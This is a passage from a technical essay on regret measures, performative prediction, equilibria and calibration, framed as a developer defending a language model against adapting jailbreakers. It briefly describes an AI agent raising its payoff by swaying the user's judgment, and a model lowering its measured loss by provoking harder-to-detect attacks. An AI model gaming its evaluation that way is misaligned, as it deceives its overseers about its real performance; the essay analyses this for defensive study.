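External regret and swap regret both measure how the alternatives would have done against the attacks that actually occurred. Christiano's essay distinguishes this comparison from one that accounts for reactions to the agent's choice. In his set-up, an agent receives an input x, gives an output y, and then learns a function f that assigns a payoff to every possible output. The agent's output may influence f. For example, if a user supplies f by scoring the possible outputs, the agent's choice may affect the user's judgment.

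Christiano distinguishes two guarantees. The first is that, for any fixed sequence of inputs and payoff functions f, the agent does almost as well as the best algorithm in the comparison class would have done with the same payoff functions. The second holds for any fixed sequence of inputs and of mappings from the agent's output y to f. It compares the agent with what an alternative algorithm would have earned after the user had reacted to that algorithm's outputs. If y is the defender's model and f reflects the attack, keeping f fixed gives external regret.

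He thinks guarantees with fixed payoff functions are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for AI control. He doesn't explain why they seem more useful, but his example suggests it is because an agent that accounts for its influence on f could raise its payoff by changing the user's judgment instead of giving better outputs.

This concern applies only partly to a defence against jailbreaks. The developer would welcome a model that discouraged attackers from refining their methods. But if the loss includes only breaches the developer notices, a model could also lower the loss by provoking attacks that are harder to detect.

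Policy regret allows for the reactions. It is the defender's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the attacks that this model would have provoked:

Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t(θ); θ),

where z_t(θ) is the attack that would have come at time t if the defender had used θ from the start.

In the refusal example, Model A (which explains its refusals) loses 0.4 on the refined attacks it provokes and 0.1 on crude ones, while Model B loses 0.5 on refined attacks and 0.2 on the crude ones it provokes. If the company always uses the same model, its regret per attack, measured against the other model, is:

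| | Loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Always B | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |

(The formal definitions also count the model in use among the alternatives, which turns the negative numbers into zeros.)

A company that keeps its external regret low will therefore end up with A, although B would halve its loss. Each use of B adds 0.1 to the external regret against A, whichever kind of attack comes. With two models and 10,000 attacks, Hedge keeps that regret below about 59, so it can use B no more than about 590 times on average. If each model faces the attacks it provokes, the company loses at least 3,880 in total, compared with 2,000 if it had always used B. An algorithm with lower external regret would use B even less. Low swap regret doesn't help either, because replacing B with A would always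 have reduced the loss by 0.1 on the same attack.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that external regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts. External regret compares the defender with someone who secretly uses a different model while the attackers keep reacting to the original one. A defender can also get low regret by drawing attacks that would beat the alternatives too. Suppose releasing a certain model leads attackers to an exploit that works on every model in the set. If the defender keeps using that model, every attack succeeds, but its regret stops growing because every alternative would also fail on those attacks.

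The conflict can also arise with opponents who have ordinary motives. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, constructed a case in which people can alter their emails slightly to get them past a spam filter. They want their emails delivered and don't care how many mistakes the filter makes otherwise. The operator has two filters, with these error rates:

| | Emails altered to pass filter 1 | Emails altered to pass filter 2 |
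|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 20% | 90% |
| Filter 2 | 5% | 25% |

Once senders have adapted to the filter in use, filter 1 has an error rate of 20 per cent and filter 2 has an error rate of 25 per cent. But an operator who always uses filter 1 has an external regret of 0.15 per email, because filter 2 would have made fewer mistakes on the same emails. Always using filter 2 gives no external regret but a policy regret of 0.05 per email. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case any sequence of choices with sublinear regret on one measure has linear regret on the other. The loss from choosing the wrong filter is fairly small here, and neither this example nor the refusal example shows how often real attackers create a conflict between the two measures.

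### Attackers who remember

Policy regret seems to be the better measure when attackers react. However, Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that no procedure can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an attacker with unlimited memory, even when the procedure is compared only with using the same model throughout.

The proof uses an attacker who reacts only to the defender's first choice. The defender uses some model first with probability p greater than zero. If the defender starts with that model, the attacker inflicts a loss of 1 on every later attack. Otherwise, the attacker inflicts none. Over T attacks, the defender's expected loss is about pT, while always using another model would have led to no loss. Yet the defender's external regret is zero, because its later choices don't affect the loss. Something similar could happen if a company's first release revealed a secret that helped attackers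 against all its later models.

Arora and colleagues get a better result with mini-batching when the attacker's behaviour depends only on the defender's current and previous m choices. The defender keeps each model for a batch of τ attacks, with τ larger than m, and gives the average loss over the batch to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, which picks the model for the next batch. The attacker's memory of earlier models affects only the first m attacks in each batch. After that, the attacks depend only on the current model.

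If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the attacks at the start of each batch. Longer batches reduce it but give the algorithm fewer rounds to learn from. If the algorithm's regret grows like √T, its policy regret grows like T^(2/3) at the best batch length.

In the refusal example, batching would lead the company to choose B. The average loss is close to 0.4 in a batch with A and close to 0.2 in a batch with B. But the company must judge each model only on the batches that used that model. If it replayed the logs from B's batches against A, A would look better again.

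Learning this way takes many attacks. Arora and colleagues apply their method to EXP3, an algorithm that needs only the loss of the model in use. With two models and an attacker who remembers one earlier choice, their regret bound after 10,000 attacks is about 2,000, or 0.2 per attack, which is no better than always using A. After a million attacks, with batches of about 47, the bound falls to about 0.043 per attack. The bound also grows in proportion to m + 1, so it becomes useless if attackers remember hundreds of earlier choices. A defender who knows m can do better by ignoring the first m losses in each batch and choosing the batch length accordingly.

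Arora and colleagues left open whether another method could improve on these rates. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) report in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that Dekel and colleagues have since proved a matching lower bound of order T^(2/3) for a defender who observes only the loss of its own choice.

### Finding the lowest-loss choice by exploring

If attackers react only to the model currently in use, low policy regret means doing nearly as well as the lowest-loss choice. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) developed a method for this problem that uses the logs without assuming they test every model fairly. They define regret as the sum over rounds t of Risk(θ_t, D(θ_t)) − Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)), where θ\* is the lowest-loss choice. They note that procedures that converge to an equilibrium do not generally keep this regret sublinear.

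When the defender deploys θ, it can replay the resulting attacks against any other model θ′ and estimate Risk(θ′, D(θ)). This isn't the loss that θ′ would have after deployment, because θ′ would provoke different attacks. But if the attacks change only gradually with the model, the difference between the two losses is at most

L·ε·(distance between θ and θ′),

where ε is the sensitivity of the attacks and L measures how strongly the loss depends on the attack. A replay therefore gives a range for the loss of a model that the defender has never deployed. The defender can discard that model if even the low end of its range is worse than the high end of another model's range. The algorithm works in phases. In each phase it deploys a spread of the remaining models for long enough to estimate the replay losses, discards what it can, and then repeats the process with half the error tolerance.

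Suppose the company in the refusal example starts with A, and this formula gives a margin of 0.3. A's loss is 0.4. B's loss in the replay is 0.5, so its loss after deployment could be from 0.2 to 0.8. The company can't rule B out, so it deploys B, finds a loss of 0.2 and discards A. But if the company had underestimated the attackers' sensitivity and used a margin of 0.05, it would have concluded that B's loss was at least 0.45 and never tried it. The method therefore depends on knowing how strongly attackers can react, which is difficult to learn without trying different models.

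Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret grows like

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2))·(Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

Here d describes how many different models the defender must explore near the best one, and it can be as large as the number of parameters. If attackers don't react, ε is zero and only the √T term remains. If they do react, the average regret falls roughly like T^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds when d = 2 and 4,096 times as many when d = 10. Even d = 2 would be slow for a learner who updates a model once a week, an example Jagadeesan and colleagues give.

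Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, objects that such a method may have to explore the whole space of models, which is often infeasible. For a language model, exploring also exposes users to versions that may be easy to attack.

More knowledge about the attackers reduces the need to explore. Jagadeesan and colleagues get regret of order √T, up to logarithms, when the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues assume that a sender can alter an email by at most δ, so the version written for a different filter would be within 2δ of the one that arrived. When a filter would classify every email in that range the same way, the operator can tell, without deploying it, how it would have performed. Their algorithm, Grinder, uses this to keep policy regret to about √T, with factors that depend on how finely the emails divide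 up the set of filters. Attackers can reword a jailbreak completely without changing the request, so it is unclear what would correspond to δ for a language model.

### Attackers who learn, and attacks that drift

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also studied an attacker that has its own interests and is learning too. They prove that the conflict between external and policy regret disappears if both sides use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning that changing the opponent's last few moves has little effect on what the algorithm does next. Hedge is stable in this sense. If attackers change their methods slowly, a short trial of another model would have been met with nearly the same attacks as those that actually came, so the two regrets are nearly equal.

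But their definition of policy regret changes only the defender's last m choices. If attackers learn slowly, it therefore misses most of the effect of using another model for a long time. In the refusal example, attackers might take thousands of attempts to go back to crude attacks after the company switched from A to B. A would still look better in a comparison over the last ten choices, even if B would be better in the long run.

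Other researchers have extended policy regret to interactions with several steps, which resemble a conversation more than a single prompt does. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that if the attacker always makes the most damaging reply to the defender's current policy, low policy regret amounts to learning a policy whose worst-case performance is nearly the best possible. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends on the defender's last m policies. Once the defender has used the same policy for m episodes, the attacker's response stops changing, so the defender can measure how well the policy does against that response.

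Jailbreakers don't follow a fixed rule, since they also pick up new ideas from elsewhere. To allow for this, *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture in which a share 1 − α responds to the model and a share α changes over time for outside reasons. Both the equilibrium and the lowest-loss choice can then move, so the paper defines regret against each of them.

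They find that retraining's regret against the moving equilibrium stays below a constant multiple of the initial distance to it plus the total distance it moves. The earlier convergence condition εβ/γ < 1 becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1, so if half of the attacks don't depend on the defender's model, the new condition allows twice the sensitivity. But always using A in the refusal example would also give zero regret on this measure.

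Lee and Zrnic make small changes to the deployed model to estimate how attackers would respond, so that they can track the lowest-loss choice as it moves. If the loss after deployment is convex in the model's parameters, the regret is of order d√T·(1 + the total distance the lowest-loss choice moves), where d is now the number of parameters. This bound is far too loose to be useful for a model with billions of parameters.

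Most of these measures compare the defender with a single model or a series of models fixed in advance. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) also allows alternatives that react to what has happened so far. In the refusal example, one such alternative would use A until a refined attack arrived, then switch to B until the attacks became crude again. Suppose attackers send ten crude attacks before they refine their methods, and go back to crude ones after a single attempt against B. The company would lose 0.1 on each of ten attacks and 0.5 on the eleventh, an average of about 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 it would lose by always using B. This only works if attackers give up their refined methods as soon as the explanations stop, which is unlikely once they have found a jailbreak that works.

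## When one guarantee yields the other

A developer can often meet the equilibrium condition by averaging, which means running a no-regret procedure for a long time and then using a mixture of all the models it produced. Whether the mixture meets the condition depends on the game and on what the attackers can see.

The main example is an invented game in which a defender has two weak points and can guard only one at a time. An attack on the guarded point fails. If the attack hits the unguarded point, the defender loses 1 at point 1 or 3 at point 2.

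| | Attack on point 1 | Attack on point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard point 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Guard point 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the defender guards point 2 with probability p, and the attacker knows p but not where the guard currently is. The expected loss is p from an attack on point 1 and 3(1 − p) from an attack on point 2. At p = ¾ both losses equal 0.75, and any other p raises one of them. The attacker can also guarantee an expected loss of 0.75 by attacking point 2 a quarter of the time. These two mixed strategies form the game's Nash equilibrium, and 0.75 is its value.

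### Two learners in a zero-sum game

Now suppose both sides learn. In round t the defender uses a mixture x_t over its models, the attacker uses a mixture q_t over its attacks, and L(x, q) is the expected loss. Let x̄ and q̄ be the averages of these mixtures over T rounds. The defender's external regret is

R_D = Σ L(x_t, q_t) − T · min over x of L(x, q̄),

because a fixed x loses T times as much against the whole run as it loses against the average attack. The attacker wants the loss to be high, so its regret is

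R_A = T · max over q of L(x̄, q) − Σ L(x_t, q_t).

The loss of the actual run appears in both lines with opposite signs. Adding them and dividing by T gives

max over q of L(x̄, q) − min over x of L(x, q̄) = (R_D + R_A)/T.

L(x̄, q̄) lies between the two terms on the left, so if the defender uses x̄ and the attacker uses q̄, neither can gain more than (R_D + R_A)/T by changing only its own mixture. The averages therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error is the sum of the two average regrets. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits this result to Freund and Schapire (1999). *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equality for networks of players who meet in pairs, as long as everyone's payoffs sum to zero.

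If both sides of the two-point game use Hedge for 10,000 rounds, each has regret of at most about 177, so the error is at most about 0.035. The defender's average mixture therefore has a worst-case loss of at most 0.785, so it guards point 2 between 74 and 79 per cent of the time.

The result depends on a competent attacker. If the attacker always attacks point 1, a no-regret defender soon guards point 1 almost all the time. Its regret and loss are both low, but its average mixture would lose almost 3 to an attack on point 2. During the run, the defender's average loss against any attacker is at most the value of the game plus R_D/T, but the mixture left at the end may be weak against attacks that the attacker neglected.

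The derivation also assumes that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) shows that if the two differ by at most δ, and both average regrets are at most ε, the players' average strategies form an equilibrium with an error of at most 2(ε + δ). That bound never falls below 2δ, however long the run. With δ = 0.1 and losses between 0 and 1, it is at least 0.2, which is too loose to be of much use.

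### Correlated equilibria

When the two sides' interests differ by more than that, the average mixtures may be far from any equilibrium. The guarantee that survives concerns pairs. List the model and the attack from every round, and draw one of these pairs at random. The pairs form a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither side could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice while the other side's choices stayed as they were. For the defender this means that, for every alternative θ′,

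E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)].

They form a correlated equilibrium if neither side could do better with any rule φ that replaces each of its choices with another, so that for the defender

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; φ(θ))].

The usual picture is a mediator who draws a pair and privately tells each side its part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, neither side gains by opting out before hearing its instruction, while in a correlated equilibrium, neither gains by disobeying after hearing it.

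These inequalities are the definitions of external and swap regret, divided by T. If both sides have low external regret, the pairs from the run are close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, and if both have low swap regret, the pairs are close to a correlated equilibrium.

Having no external regret guarantees much less outside zero-sum games. Suppose two companies exchange reports about jailbreaks in one of two formats, and each gains 1 per report when their formats match. Each format has a fast version and a slow version, and using the slow one lowers a company's payoff by 0.1. If the companies switch back and forth in step between the two slow versions, each gets 0.9 per report. A company that stuck to any single choice would match the other only half the time and get at most 0.5, so neither company has any external regret. Yet both always use a slow version, which is worse than the fast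 one whatever the other company does. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) proves that coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of such choices. Both companies do have swap regret, because replacing each slow version with its fast one would raise their payoffs by 0.1 per report.

Holding learners to a tougher benchmark does not necessarily narrow the set of equilibria they can reach. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers learners who do nearly as well as alternatives that may change a limited number of times. In a fixed game, their play can still end up at any coarse correlated equilibrium.

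Low swap regret is easier to achieve than researchers once thought. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) proves that if some algorithm can keep external regret low, another can keep swap regret low. Peng and Rubinstein's *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm whose average swap regret falls below any fixed level after a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of choices. Earlier methods needed more rounds than there were choices.

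### A theorem for any reaction

Farina and Perdomo get an equilibrium from no regret without assuming that the attacker learns, or even that it has goals. They let D be any rule that assigns a distribution of attacks to each model. A deterministic algorithm chooses θ_1, …, θ_T, and each attack z_t is drawn from D(θ_t). If the loss is bounded and the algorithm's external regret is at most Regret(T), then the uniform mixture over θ_1, …, θ_T is Regret(T)/T-stable:

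E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ min over θ′ of E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + Regret(T)/T.

Here θ is drawn uniformly from the T models, and z is drawn from D(θ). The expectation also averages over which attacks occurred during training. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix an alternative θ′. The mixture's expected disadvantage against θ′ is the average over t of E[ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).
2. Replace each of these expectations with the difference on the attack z_t that actually came. Because the algorithm is deterministic, the past attacks determine θ_t, and z_t is then a fresh draw from D(θ_t). Each replacement therefore has an expected error of zero, whatever happened earlier. (Probabilists call such a sequence of errors a martingale difference sequence.)
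3. The average of ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′) remains, and by the regret bound it is at most Regret(T)/T.

The proof never compares D(θ) with D(θ′), so the attacks may change abruptly as the model changes. This avoids both the missing fixed points and the PPAD-hardness that single models face. But for the same reason, the theorem does not show that the mixture's loss is low compared with the losses other models would have on the attacks they would provoke. In the refusal example, the result is a mixture that is almost entirely Model A, the worse of the two. Farina and Perdomo cite cases in which the stable solution has the highest loss of all.

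In the threshold example, where the outcome is 0 if θ > ½ and 1 otherwise, retraining on the latest outcome never settles. Farina and Perdomo's defender instead retrains on all the outcomes so far, which with squared loss means using their average. Starting from 0, the defender uses 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½. The outcomes keep alternating, so no single model fits them better than ½ does. The regret bound is ln T + 1, so after 1,000 rounds the mixture is within about 0.008 of meeting the equilibrium condition. Its loss also approaches ¼, the lowest possible, although the theorem does not guarantee this in general.

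The bound above holds on average over possible training runs. Farina and Perdomo also prove a bound that holds with high probability for a single run, but it has an extra term of order √(d/T), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, this second bound is uninformative unless there are also billions of attacks.

The theorem extends to any number of companies whose models jointly affect the attacks. If each company runs a no-regret algorithm on the attacks it faces, the joint mixture is stable for all of them. This is relevant to jailbreakers who practise on one company's model and then attack another's. In another extension, attacks depend on every model released so far. The guarantee then covers only the sequence in which the models were actually released. If the developer later draws from the same models in a different order, attackers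 who remember earlier models may respond differently.

Conversely, a developer who always uses a model that meets the equilibrium condition has no expected regret against any alternative fixed in advance, as long as the attacks come from D(θ). Some regret remains against the best alternative chosen in hindsight because of chance. If the attackers stop behaving as D describes, the guarantee no longer holds, whereas a no-regret procedure would adapt.

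### An attacker who sees the draw

The theorem allows D to react to the model in use, so the algorithm must have low regret even against an attacker who sees θ_t before choosing z_t. Gradient descent achieves this for convex losses on a bounded convex set. Its regret is at most 1.5·G·W·√T, where G is the largest possible slope of the loss and W is the width of the set. As explained earlier, no procedure can guarantee low regret against such an attacker for an arbitrary finite set of models.

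In the two-point game, let θ be the probability of guarding point 2. The expected loss is θ for an attack on point 1 and 3(1 − θ) for an attack on point 2. Both losses are linear in θ and therefore convex, with G = 3 and W = 1, so gradient descent has an average regret of at most 0.045 after 10,000 attacks. The theorem applies if attackers know θ but do not know which point has the guard.

Now suppose the attacker sees which point is guarded before each attack, and so always attacks the other one. The table shows how the average loss per attack depends on how often the defender guards point 2.

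| Share of the time guarding point 2 | Defender's loss | Loss of the best fixed guard on the same attacks | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ½ | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ¾ | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A defender who guards point 2 a fraction p of the time loses 3 − 2p per attack. Against the same attacks, always guarding point 1 would have lost 3(1 − p), and always guarding point 2 would have lost p. The regret is therefore the larger of p and 3(1 − p), which is never below 0.75. Every mixture misses the equilibrium condition by at least that much, so no algorithm could satisfy the theorem's premise.

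Against an attacker who sees the draw, the defender does best by always guarding point 2, the more valuable point, and loses 1 per attack. A defender who tried to minimise regret would instead randomise, guarding point 2 three quarters of the time, and lose 1.5 per attack.

A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so gradient descent on them has no such regret bound. A developer can instead train several networks and treat the probabilities of using them as θ, which makes the expected loss linear in θ again. This works only if attackers can't tell which network they face. If the developer draws one network for a whole conversation, an attacker may recognise it from the first few answers and choose an attack to suit it. Drawing a new network for each answer would make this harder, but might make the conversation less consistent.

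### The average of training and the last model

These results apply to the mixture over a whole run, but developers normally deploy the last model. In the two-point game, the last model may guard point 1 with near certainty, even if the defender guarded point 2 for three quarters of the run.

Learning tends to produce such swings. When the defender mostly guards point 2, the attacker learns to attack point 1, so the defender moves its guard there and the attacker returns to point 2. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad class of no-regret procedures, including Hedge, in an idealised form where learning is continuous. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to where it started infinitely often. Hedge does worse when it learns in separate steps. *Chaos,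 Extremism and Optimism* (2020) reviews proofs that both players' mixtures then drift to the edge, where some options have almost no probability, even if the equilibrium uses all of them. In the two-point game, a defender near the edge leaves one point almost unguarded.

Randomness alone can prevent a mixture from settling. In *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020) consider games with two options per side whose only equilibrium is mixed, as in the two-point game. Each side sees the other's actual moves but not the probabilities behind them. They prove that the two sides' mixtures can't reliably converge to the equilibrium if both use procedures that have the best possible regret rate and depend in a regular way on the opponent's average past behaviour.

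The defender's probabilities keep swinging even if the attacker has settled on attacking point 2 a quarter of the time. Guarding either point then has the same expected loss, but by chance one choice will have a lower total loss. After T attacks, the difference is typically of order √T. Hedge multiplies this difference by a learning rate of order 1/√T, so its effect on the defender's probabilities does not shrink as T grows. A smaller learning rate would reduce the swings, but Hedge would no longer achieve the best regret rate.

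Some algorithms make the last mixture converge when each side learns how all its options would have done against the other's exact mixture. One approach, called optimism, counts the latest result twice, with the second count serving as a guess at the next result. Cai and colleagues instead turn average convergence into last-round convergence by having each side play the running average of the mixtures that an ordinary algorithm would have chosen. Each side works out from the results what that algorithm would have observed. With d options, the error after T rounds is of order (log d)/T. This method needs losses that are linear in the mixture, so it works for probabilities over a fixed list of models but not for network weights. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet fully understand the best attainable rate, even for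 simple zero-sum games.

Convergence is slower if each side sees only its own losses. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last mixture's error after T rounds then can't shrink faster than about T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/2) for the average. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average and at least 100 million for the last mixture. As the attacker approaches its equilibrium mixture, the defender's options look more equally good, so the defender learns less from its losses.

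A developer who logs attacks also sees the opponent's moves. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that, with this information, the last mixture can converge at the T^(−1/2) rate.

*The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) reviews results showing that, in general games, this family of procedures reliably converges only to strict equilibria, where each side has exactly one best response. Neither side randomises in a strict equilibrium, so the two-point game has none. A defence that depends on randomness will therefore tend to keep shifting if the developer keeps updating it with these procedures.

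Using the mixture over the whole run avoids these problems, but the developer has to keep many old models available and choose among them at random. Averaging the models' weights into one network is not a substitute. Fiegel and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that the averaged parameters meet the equilibrium condition when εβ/γ < 1 and the loss is strongly convex, but the strong convexity requirement excludes neural networks.

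### Attackers who steer the learner

An attacker who understands how the defender learns can accept poor results now to put the defender in a worse position later. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study how much the attacker can gain this way. They compare the attacker's average payoff per round with its payoff in a Stackelberg game where the attacker commits to a mixture of attacks first and the defender gives its best response. (In the Stackelberg game described earlier, the defender committed first.) They prove that, under mild assumptions, the attacker can get at least about its Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret defender.

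The attacker may gain considerably more if the defender favours whichever model has the best total record, as Hedge does. The following table adapts their example. Each cell gives the attacker's gain, then the defender's.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Attack Y | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An attacker that commits to any fixed mixture of X and Y gains at most 0 per round. Suppose the attacker uses X for 500 rounds and then Y for 500, against a defender that always uses the model with the highest total so far. After the first half, Model 1 has a total of 5, Model 2 has −500 and Model 3 has 0. The defender has used Model 1, and the attacker has gained nothing. After the switch to Y, Model 1 falls behind Model 3 within about six rounds. Model 2 is the best choice against Y, but it needs the entire second half to make up its deficit.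 The defender therefore uses Model 3 almost until the end, and the attacker gains 2 in each of those rounds, or nearly 1,000 in total.

The defender has almost no external regret, because none of the three models would have earned more than 0 over the whole run. But using Model 2 whenever it used Model 3 would have earned it almost 500 more, so its swap regret is high. Deng and colleagues prove that the attacker can't get noticeably more than the Stackelberg benchmark if the defender has low swap regret. Low external regret is also enough if the game is zero-sum, or if the defender has only two options, in which case it implies low swap regret.

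The attacker doesn't need to know the details of the defender's algorithm, because the same plan works against any procedure that relies on total records in this way. A developer who retrains on all past attacks with equal weight has a similar weakness, since a long period of one kind of attack could delay the model's response to another.

In a zero-sum game, the defender's regret limits what such planning can achieve. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the game and the defender's update rule. The attacker's total gain is at most the value of the game times T, plus the defender's regret. In the two-point game, with 10,000 attacks against a defender who uses Hedge, the bound is 7,500 plus about 177.

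They show that an attacker can actually obtain an extra gain of this order in two ways. It can play its equilibrium mixture and benefit while the defender is still learning which options are bad. This gains it an amount of order 1/η, where η is the learning rate, but nothing in the two-point game, because both guards are equally good against that mixture. The attacker can also alternate between mixtures, so that the defender is always responding to the previous one, for a gain of order ηT. A learning rate of order 1/√T balances the two and limits the extra gain to order √T, so the usual setting for low regret also limits exploitation best.

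Noise in what the defender observes does not generally remove this extra gain. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) finds that a well-informed attacker can still gain an amount of order √T at the usual learning rate.

But finding the best plan may be difficult. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan whose gain per round is within a certain constant of the best plan's when the game is not zero-sum and the learner belongs to a broad class that includes Hedge. In zero-sum games, an attacker can simply play its best reply to the defender's current mixture each round, and its total gain will be within the defender's regret bound of the maximum.

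The hardness result offers a defender little protection in practice, because it concerns finding an optimal plan in worst-case games. A simple plan can be enough, since the attacker in the table above gained nearly 1 per round by switching attacks once.

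## Calibrated forecasting and whether the opponent sees the forecast

Forecasting against an opponent is a simple case in which researchers know fairly precisely how much secrecy helps. Each day a forecaster announces a probability of rain, and a rainmaker who wants the forecasts to look bad decides whether it rains. The forecaster corresponds to the defender and the rainmaker to the attacker. As in the game with two weak points, the outcome depends heavily on whether the rainmaker sees the forecast before deciding.

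### The calibration score

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, measure the shortfall by grouping the days by forecast. Suppose the forecaster has announced x on n(x) of the T days so far, and it rained on a fraction ā(x) of those days. The calibration score is

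K = Σ (n(x)/T)·|ā(x) − x|,

where the sum runs over every forecast x that the forecaster has used. Here is an invented record of 40 days:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 11 | 55% | +0.15 | +3 |
| 50% | 20 | 4 | 20% | −0.30 | −6 |

Each forecast accounts for half the days, so the score is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.225. The gap is the number of rainy days minus the number the forecasts implied.

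Calibrated forecasts are useful even to people who know nothing about how the forecaster works. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, give the example of a planner who earns $100 from a picnic if the day is dry and loses $900 if it rains. The picnic is worth holding when the chance of rain is below 10 per cent. If the forecasts are calibrated, a planner who follows that rule will do about as well, on average, as one who chose the better option in hindsight between always holding the picnic and never holding it.

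### Why a predictable forecaster fails

Suppose it rains when the forecast is below 50 per cent and stays dry otherwise. Forecasts below 50 per cent are then too low by more than 0.5, and all other forecasts are too high by at least 0.5. The calibration score therefore can't fall below 0.5, whatever the forecaster does.

The rainmaker has to know the forecast to do this, but if the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, the rainmaker can work it out from the past weather. So no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every sequence of weather, as Dawid and Oakes each showed in 1985.

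Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve calibration by drawing each forecast at random, even if the rainmaker knows the probabilities used for the draw, as long as the rainmaker decides whether it rains before seeing the result. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, outlines their method, which turns calibration into a problem of minimizing swap regret (how much the best rule for replacing each choice with another would have reduced total loss).

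The forecaster treats each possible forecast, such as 0, 1, 2 per cent and so on, as one of its options. Its loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. The average of this loss is called the Brier score. In the record above, replacing 40 per cent with 55 per cent on the first 20 days would have lowered the total loss from 5.4 to 4.95. In general, replacing x with the actual frequency ā(x) saves

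n(x)·(ā(x) − x)².

Apart from rounding, the swap regret is the sum of these savings over all forecasts. If it averages δ per day, the calibration score is at most √δ, so any procedure with low swap regret produces calibrated forecasts. Peng gives the bound √(dδ) for d possible outcomes instead of two.

### Hedging against past errors

Foster and Hart found a simpler procedure, which they call forecast-hedging. The forecaster chooses today's forecast so that today's error will tend to offset past errors, whatever the weather does. With forecasts restricted to a grid such as 0, 10, 20, …, 100 per cent, it works as follows:

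1. Calculate the gap for each forecast on the grid.
2. If some forecast has a gap of zero, announce it.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a positive gap and the higher one a negative gap. There is always such a pair, because the gap can't be negative at 0 per cent or positive at 100 per cent.
4. Announce one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

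Suppose the forecaster in the record above has since used all the other forecasts too, and none has a gap of zero. The gaps at 40 and 50 per cent are 3 and −6, so the forecaster announces 40 per cent with probability ⅔ and 50 per cent with probability ⅓. The table shows how the gap changes in each case.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 40% (probability ⅔) | 3 becomes 3.6 | 3 becomes 2.6 |
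| Forecast 50% (probability ⅓) | −6 becomes −5.5 | −6 becomes −6.5 |
| Expected rise in the sum of squared gaps | 0.72 | 0.59 |

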